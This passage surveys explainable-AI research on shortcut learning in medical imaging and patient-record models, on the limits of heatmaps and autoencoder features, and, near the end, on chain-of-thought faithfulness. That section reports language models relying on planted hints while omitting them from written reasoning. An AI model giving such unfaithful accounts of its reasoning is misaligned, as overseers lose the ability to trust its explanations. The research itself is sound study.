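The age curve shows how a doctor would read such a model. The score is flat at about −0.27 until age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. A score of *s* multiplies the odds of death by *e*ˢ, so a patient whose other scores cancel out has a predicted risk of 8.5% at age 40, 10.9% at 70 and 14.7% at 86. A doctor can compare these risks with experience without knowing how the algorithm fitted the curve.

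The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, but it can't show what causes them. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement, which can change people's health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second may mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the data, since the estimates are less certain at that age.

The model had learned the asthma pattern as well, but this time the researchers could see it in a single term. They could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Training shifts every term so that its average over the patients is zero, so deleting one doesn't bias the other predictions up or down. However, the researchers couldn't estimate the right value for a redrawn term from the records, because hardly any of the asthmatic patients in them went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma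 term may not remove the whole pattern either, because other terms, such as the one for wheezing, could capture part of the same effect.

Two other terms looked suspicious because they lowered the predicted risk: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They possibly did so because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers had missed this because their rule learner produced no rule about it. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old neural network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Reading the model therefore uncovered likely faults that nobody had suspected, without a drop in accuracy to prompt the search. Doctors would still have to confirm that treatment explains them.

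Caruana and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy with that of other methods, both on pneumonia and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
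| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The random forest and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, did not do clearly better than the additive model with pairs. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with that additive model.

Making the models readable therefore did not reduce their accuracy here, but a model can still be too large to read in full. The readmission model, from the second task, has 4,456 terms, more than anyone will study. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor can follow that explanation, but it would not reveal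 a dangerous term that matters only for other patients.

### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

An X-ray has no list of features to plot, so researchers have had to audit image models in other ways. The network described earlier, which could recognise a hospital by a metal token, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The team used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the first two sources, separately and together, and tested them on all three.

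| Trained on | NIH (AUC) | Mount Sinai (AUC) | NIH and Mount Sinai combined (AUC) | Indiana (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources has a high AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but on either hospital's patients alone it does no better than a network trained only on that hospital. The high score comes from the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we pair every sick patient in the combined test with every healthy one, in roughly 73% of the pairs the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. A model can rank all those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking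 patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

To test whether the networks used this shortcut, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the networks relied on the shortcut more. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since that collection contains only 39 cases of pneumonia.

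Tests at different hospitals revealed the fault, and heatmaps only suggested how a network could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues made the heatmaps not for the pneumonia networks but for a separate network trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens and much else. In a typical NIH image, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens wouldn't hide the hospital.

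The same problem can arise within one hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

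### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Most had taken their positive and negative images from different places, so telling the sources apart was enough to predict the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the original developers had mostly published instructions instead of finished models, so DeGrave's team trained hundreds of versions of its own.

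Their first dataset was assembled in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on the second. Networks trained on the second also did much worse on the first, even though the Spanish images all came from a single region. Simpler models showed similar drops. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

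After seeing the drop in accuracy, DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to find its cause. They made heatmaps with a method called expected gradients, which gradually changes a reference image into the image under study, adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way, and averages the result over many reference images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the image's edges or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

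The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included most of the features the detectors relied on.

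To confirm individual cues, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These numbers come from a few images and don't measure how much each cue mattered overall.

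The explanations also pointed to cues that testing at another hospital could miss. A patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a network that relied on position could still do well on the second one. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured a loss of half the performance at new hospitals, but they only estimated how much of the remaining half came from cues like position.

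Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This check doesn't depend on heatmaps, but it can rule out only the kinds of difference its networks are designed to detect.

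### Chest drains and marks on the skin

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported that most X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in one large dataset contained such a drain. A network can therefore do well on this dataset by finding the drain. But the patients who most need the network are those in an emergency department who have not yet been diagnosed and so have no drain.

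*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) compared a network's performance on cases with and without drains. The network, trained on 24,000 images, had an AUC of 0.85 with drains, 0.77 without and 0.81 overall. An earlier study on the NIH images found a larger difference, with an AUC of 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC in that study was 0.87, which overstated how well the network worked on untreated patients.

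In these studies, people with medical knowledge found the fault by looking at the images and then splitting the results by whether there was a drain. They were not prompted by a drop in accuracy at another hospital, and such a drop might never have appeared, because doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain. Like the asthma pattern, this correlation comes from medical care.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) searched automatically for groups of images on which a network did unusually badly. The proportion of images showing a drain in these groups differed from the average. The researchers, who knew the earlier work, then found that the network's confidence was higher when there was a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Drains also seemed to explain much of a difference in accuracy between men and women, which was statistically significant in the original data but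 not after the researchers balanced the proportion of drains.

Checking for this shortcut requires labels showing which images contain drains, and CheXpert, a widely used dataset, has none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore first trained another network to detect the drains. That network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and the researchers discarded every X-ray for which its answer was uncertain.

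In skin images, too, people noticed many of the suspicious features just by looking. According to *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images*, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a common source of training data, contains rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles, black frames and marks drawn by doctors. Such marks can affect a diagnosis. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a network that rated several benign moles as more dangerous when they had surgical markings beside them, and so correctly cleared significantly fewer benign moles. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) grouped heatmaps of skin images from this archive, as SpRAy does, to search for such features without choosing a suspect feature in advance.

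### The outline of the brain

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and changes its tissue. Before a network looks for the disease on an MRI scan, software usually removes the skull and everything else outside the brain from the image. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (first titled *Pfungst and Clever Hans*), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined whether this step gives the networks an unintended cue.

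They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex. They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, some with the skull and some without. In six versions, they made every point either black or white, which removed the grey shades that distinguish types of tissue. They trained up to 30 networks on each version.

Removing the skull from the full grey images raised the networks' average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. With the skull removed, accuracy on the three black-and-white versions was still between 78.1% and 81.6%. The version with the lowest threshold showed little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet the networks reached 78.1% with it, compared with less than 63% for a similar silhouette of the whole head. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation placed most of the relevance at the edge of the brain.

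The heatmaps confirmed what Tinauer and colleagues had suspected about skull removal from the start. The silhouettes are better evidence because they show that a network can reach nearly full accuracy from images that don't show the tissue, though they don't prove that a network trained on grey images doesn't use tissue. The study found few significant differences between the stripped versions, but each test set had only about 300 scans, so it could have missed moderate ones.

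Tinauer and colleagues call the result a Clever Hans effect, but that seems too strong, because brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease and doctors already measure brain volume when diagnosing it. The outline is better described as an inadequate feature, because it misses finer changes in tissue. It would be a spurious feature if the software cut around patients' brains differently from healthy ones for reasons unrelated to shrinkage, and the experiment can't exclude this possibility.

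*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) cites a study that traced a bias in a public set of brain tumour scans to the radiologists who had selected single slices from each scan. This is a clearer parallel to the horse, because the radiologists may have unintentionally given away part of the answer, as Hans's questioners did.

### Audits of medical foundation models

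The medical version of CLIP that matched chest X-rays by their printed text had inherited this flaw from CLIP. BIFOLD, the research institute behind that finding, calls CLIP and other foundation models "a single point of failure" in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, and adds that common benchmarks don't reveal the problem. In this case, an explanation revealed the fault in an opaque medical model before any test at another hospital had detected it.

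Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are harder to audit because one model handles many diagnoses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general and medical models on chest X-rays and found failures on particular diagnoses that the average score concealed. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses so that differences in illness between groups wouldn't look like bias. They repeated the main test on a set in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, because labels in large datasets often come from written reports and can be wrong. An audit like this shows where a model fails but not which feature causes the failure.

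What an audit can find also depends on what has been recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard medical audit, which splits patients by attributes such as age or sex, can't detect a fault caused by an unrecorded property of the image. An alternative is to search the model's activations for groups with many errors, but developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so the property that causes the errors may leave little trace there. Sometimes the trace is clear, though. When Zech and colleagues analysed the internal features of their X-ray images, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did.

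### Should medicine use only models that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to post hoc explanations mainly because they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Heatmaps also don't show how the network used the part of the image they highlight, so heatmaps for two different classes can look almost the same.

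Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. When the features already have a meaning, as in a table of patient records, she argues that careful work on the data often removes the difference. In one of her examples, from criminal justice, a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as a secret commercial model. She therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

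The results of Caruana and colleagues support her view when the data are patient records. Their readable model performed as well as its rivals, and a doctor could question its terms, while the neural networks of the 1990s contained an unknown number of faults like the asthma term. Even then, reading the model isn't enough, since people noticed the asthma term only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous.

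Images are harder because their raw features have no fixed meaning. A given pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and lung in the next, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. One of the simpler models that DeGrave and colleagues tested was a logistic regression, which is readable in principle, but its inputs were 1,024 numbers computed by a neural network. People could read the weights without knowing what the numbers stood for, and the model still failed on images from new hospitals. Zech and colleagues note that their network had almost seven million parameters, and they consider the transparency called for in medical guidelines incompatible with deep learning.

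One way around this is to measure features that doctors already understand. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* compares a deep network with a classifier that uses defined measurements of a skin lesion, and its title claims similar performance. But the researchers had to leave out images with hair, ink or lesions that extended beyond the picture, because these prevented the measurements. Filtering, including a limit of one lesion per patient, reduced the set from 668 images to 349. A clinic can't choose its patients that way, so equal accuracy on the remaining images would only partly meet Rudin's condition.

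Rudin's answer is to build networks whose reasoning people can read. One such design compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities, so a doctor can see which earlier cases the decision rests on. The network still learns what counts as similar, however. Two X-ray patches might match because both show diseased tissue or because both came from the same scanner, and a doctor may not be able to tell which by comparing them. To find out, a researcher would have to change the sharpness or contrast of one patch and check whether the patches still match.

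## Do explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects?

In most of the cases so far, the researchers had another reason to look for a fault. DeGrave and colleagues had already seen their networks fail at a new hospital, Tinauer and colleagues suspected skull removal before making any heatmaps, and Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow themselves. The tag on the horse pictures was a surprise. But a few surprises can't show how often explanations reveal a hidden flaw, because researchers have little reason to publish heatmaps in which they found nothing. To measure that rate, someone has to build a flaw into a model and show the explanations to people who don't know about it.

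### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

A heatmap can't reveal a network's flaw if it would look the same for a different network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer and continuing until no trained weights remained. After each step they made new heatmaps and measured how closely these resembled the originals.

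When the researchers randomised layers of the network, the heatmaps of the plain gradient, the sensitivity analysis described earlier, changed as they should. So did those of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

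With integrated gradients, a relative of the method that DeGrave and colleagues used, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies each gradient by a pixel value, so the bird's shape shows through even when the gradients mean nothing, and a person looking at the heatmap would not notice that anything was wrong.

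In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on these images by memorising the shuffled labels, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures much like these heatmaps.

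*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes part of this result to the pictures used. If a photograph shows a single object, there is little else to highlight. The researchers made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. So the method responds to the network in some images, but a viewer can't tell whether it has done so in an ordinary photograph. Passing these checks shows only that a method's heatmaps depend on the network, not that they can reveal a flaw.

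### Planting a flaw and asking people to find it

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class. For bone age, for example, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of children before puberty. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, while the blur is spread over much of the image and has no outline.

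The researchers then confirmed that the networks had learned the flaw. They added the signal to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class with the signal. They called a network flawed if its answer switched in more than 85% of cases, and sound if it switched in fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays follow.

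| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. Heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much for sound networks as for flawed ones, although it hardly affected the sound networks' answers. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps even matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71).

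The bottom row represents a user who has never seen a tagged image. The similarity is weak for every method except guided backpropagation, so the flaw changed the heatmaps somewhat. That doesn't help the user much, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and the user has no sound network to compare with. All the methods did poorly on the blur, even on images that contained it.

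The team also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept vector affects a class's score. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two, without false alarms for sound networks, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they couldn't distinguish flawed networks from sound ones. A method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer also required them to start from an image with the signal.

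Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other nothing. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
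|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. People who saw an explanation gave it a 3 instead of a 4, and these differences were statistically significant. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training images gave the sound model the same rating. Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV rated the flawed model below the middle. TCAV tests concepts that somebody has chosen, so it worked for people who already had the right suspicion.

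These results look worse than those of the husky experiment, but the students in that experiment had seen two errors that pointed to snow. Snow is also easier to name than a blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, compared explanations of flawed and sound models in a different way. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations after all. Both conclusions could be true, because a person who has only one model may miss a difference that a program can measure between two.

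### A feature can matter without predicting anything

Even a heatmap that correctly describes the network can suggest a flaw where there is none. Suppose a disease and age both raise blood pressure, but old and young people get the disease equally often. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to show how a model can need age as an input even though age is unrelated to the disease.

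Let *y* be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Let *d* be the effect of age on blood pressure, which is −2, 0 or 2 with equal chances. The model receives two features:

*x*₁ = *y* + *d* (blood pressure)

*x*₂ = *d* (age)

The best rule that uses blood pressure (*x*₁) alone is right for two thirds of patients, because a blood pressure of 1 can come from a sick middle-aged patient or a healthy old one. Any rule that uses age (*x*₂) alone is right half the time, no better than guessing. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *y*, so a model that subtracts age from blood pressure is always right.

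This model gives blood pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −1. For an old, sick patient, *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 2, so the two features contribute 3 and −2 to the score. A doctor who saw these numbers might wrongly conclude that old age protects people from the disease, or that the model discriminates by age. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable because it has no relation to the answer itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

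By contrast, the watermark in the otter example predicted the answer well by itself, and a model that ignored it would have been safer. Removing age from the disease model would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 67%. A developer can't tell from an attribution whether a feature is like the watermark or like age.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this for an informative feature *x*₁ and a suppressor *x*₂, whose noise has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The best linear model gives *x*₂ a weight of −*c* *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of *x*₁. If *c* is 0.9 and *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.8 times that of the informative feature in magnitude. LIME, LRP and integrated gradients, among other common methods,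 also give importance to suppressors.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the answer. Age influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the disease, so an attribution that highlights age describes the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that age is related to the disease.

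A common test of attributions doesn't catch this mistake. Researchers delete the features with high scores and call the attribution faithful if the model gets worse. Deleting age makes the model much worse, so the test confirms that age is important. Editing an input can also mislead. If an experimenter changes *x*₂ alone, the output changes, but in real patients a difference in age shifts both features and leaves *x*₁ − *x*₂ unchanged.

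Readable models have the same problem, since few models are easier to read than *x*₁ − *x*₂. Haufe and colleagues extend the point to models that add up curves, like the pneumonia model. One remedy, the Pattern method, computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output across many cases, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, so the method correctly assigns no importance to age, the suppressor.

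### What highlights a watermark

A heatmap could highlight a watermark even if the network doesn't use it as evidence of the species, because the network might have to subtract a translucent mark to recognize the animal underneath. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation, called suppression, against others in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the mark was a spurious correlation. In the second, half of each had one, so the mark was uncorrelated with the species. The third had no watermarks. The team trained 25 networks on each version.

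The networks that could use the watermark did so. Their AUC was 0.92 on images like their training images and 0.79 on images where the mark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test images. If attributions show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much more important in the first group's heatmaps.

The watermark was hardly more important when it had been spurious in training than when it had been uninformative. The researchers used five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings that had exposed the tag on the horse pictures. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one. Depending on the method, the presence of the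 mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while its role in training, spurious or uninformative, explained 2% to 3%.

Suppression can't be the main reason either, because the watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in the image. To check this, they reversed the code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The images looked the same and the networks performed as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now received less importance than the same area without it. The basic LRP rule shows how this can happen, since it multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, so a pixel whose value is zero receives no importance.

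The team also tested a diffuse signal by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures in another collection. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Darkness was as good a clue as brightness, yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images than in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

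The study's conclusion is somewhat too broad. The researchers dropped the signs of the scores, so a mark that counted as evidence for "dog" looked the same as one that counted against it. They tested only one kind of network and used each method's default settings. The watermark also slightly lowered the performance of the networks that had never seen one, from an AUC of 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half had the mark, so their heatmaps were justified in giving it some importance. The balanced networks are a better comparison because the mark didn't affect their performance, and their heatmaps still highlighted it.

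The discovery of the horse tag still holds despite this criticism, because Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the classifier's answers by editing the tag, and a second model's heatmaps did not highlight the tag in the same pictures. Without the edits, though, the heatmaps would have been much weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Sparse autoencoders might seem better suited to finding an unsuspected flaw. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each unit and name it, for example "refusal". Unlike with a probe, nobody has to think of watermarks beforehand, because a unit for them might turn up.

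*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this often fails. The units depend on the autoencoder's training data. Kissane and others (2024) found a unit for refusing requests in activations from chats, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text, although the language model was the same. Kantamneni and others (2024) got more encouraging results where training data were scarce or corrupted and the spurious feature was simple, and their work suggested that autoencoders can help find mislabelled examples. However, the method often found nothing on data unlike the training data.

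That is a serious weakness for this purpose, because a spurious correlation causes harm when the data change. Lee and colleagues also explain why the name of a unit can be wrong. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active for the word "doctor" could then represent the profession or the gender, and more text of the same kind can't show which. A translation model that uses this unit to choose masculine words is biased if the unit represents the profession, but may be working correctly if it represents gender. Sentences about women doctors would separate the two, but a researcher must already have thought of the problem to write them.

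### When a language model explains itself

Language models can describe their reasoning in words, which are easier to read than a heatmap or a list of units. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person could look through these steps for a reason that shouldn't affect the answer.

Researchers test such explanations by planting a cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question, adding that a Stanford professor favoured a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switched to that option, the cue was very probably the reason, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. They used another language model as the judge instead of searching for keywords, because a chain of thought can mention a cue without relying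 on it.

Developers train reasoning models by trial and reward to work through a problem in writing. When these models relied on a hint in experiments by Chen and others (2025), they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The written reasoning may instead give a sensible argument for the hinted answer, which is more misleading than no explanation.

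Reasoning models still do better than ordinary language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although it used only one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning is frequently unfaithful in natural settings, where nobody has planted a hint. It also matters whether one checks a model's private thinking or its final answer, since the two can differ in what they mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference.

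The researchers whose hint cited a Stanford professor argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an option, and the text might then give the reasons that actually supported it. This is a fair objection to calling every explanation that omits the hint false, but someone searching for a spurious correlation still can't learn from the text that the hint changed the answer.

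In another kind of experiment, researchers cut a model's reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If the model reaches the same answer despite a wrong step, the answer didn't depend on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors and measured whether the rest of the text followed them. According to its subtitle, the result depended on the difficulty of the task, so a test on one set of questions can't show whether a model relies on its reasoning in general.

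### Seeing what one expects

The person viewing an explanation can also misjudge it. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight the tissue she considers cancerous will tend to trust the diagnosis, even though the tissue may be highlighted only because it is bright. If the heatmap highlights something else, she may dismiss the model, even though it may have found a pattern that no radiologist knows. Haufe and colleagues point out that expert judgement can fail in both ways and therefore can't be the only test of an explanation.

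Haufe and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and models, and in which the trust that explanations created was unrelated to how well the model worked. In one, Bansal and others found that people who saw explanations accepted the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Haufe and colleagues also describe how an error can reinforce itself. If a model always uses age as a suppressor, its explanations will always highlight age. Doctors may come to believe that age matters for the disease, and then take the next explanation that highlights age as confirmation.

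The sanity checks show how easily this can happen with images. People expect a heatmap of a bird to show a bird, and some methods produce one even from a network with random weights. But none of these results separates the effect of expectation from the difficulty of noticing something odd. An experiment could separate them by showing all viewers the same heatmaps and telling different viewers different things about the model. The warnings in the study of 200 people come close to this. Among people who saw TCAV and among those who saw no explanation, the warning lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3. Among people who saw the other two kinds of explanation, it did not change that rating. So what people were told to look for seems to have influenced some of their judgements, but not consistently.

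### From a suspicion to a test

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this evidence and still use explanations to identify possible flaws, which they then test by other means. Orgad and colleagues rate research on explanations partly by whether anyone has carried out the action it suggests and measured the effect. The best cases in medicine and image recognition meet that standard, because the researchers swapped the markers on X-rays or pasted the tag onto a car. When such a test is available, a false alarm wastes an afternoon of work but doesn't lead researchers to discard a good model. But the test can't help with a flaw that nobody noticed from the explanation, such as the blur.

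Researchers can compare explanation methods on planted flaws to learn which are worth using to find flaws nobody suspects. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, did this with recordings of emotional speech. They added a cough at a random moment to every recording labelled "happy". A network trained on the original recordings recognised happiness with an AUC of 0.761, and one trained with the coughs reached 0.943.

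The method works like LIME, but it silences tenth-of-a-second pieces of a recording instead of greying out patches of an image. It then trains a random forest, rather than LIME's linear formula, to predict the network's output from which pieces are missing. The pieces the forest relies on most form the explanation. For the network trained with coughs, these were mainly the coughs. The method's scores separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an average AUC of 0.92.

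Bolaños and colleagues believe that these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. Their experiment doesn't test that, since they knew about the coughs and nobody unaware of them listened to the recordings. In the example they show, the network trained without coughs relied mainly on the word "great", but it also gave some importance to a cough. A developer would have to decide how much importance is suspicious, which is the same difficulty that networks without the flaw caused with the hospital tag.

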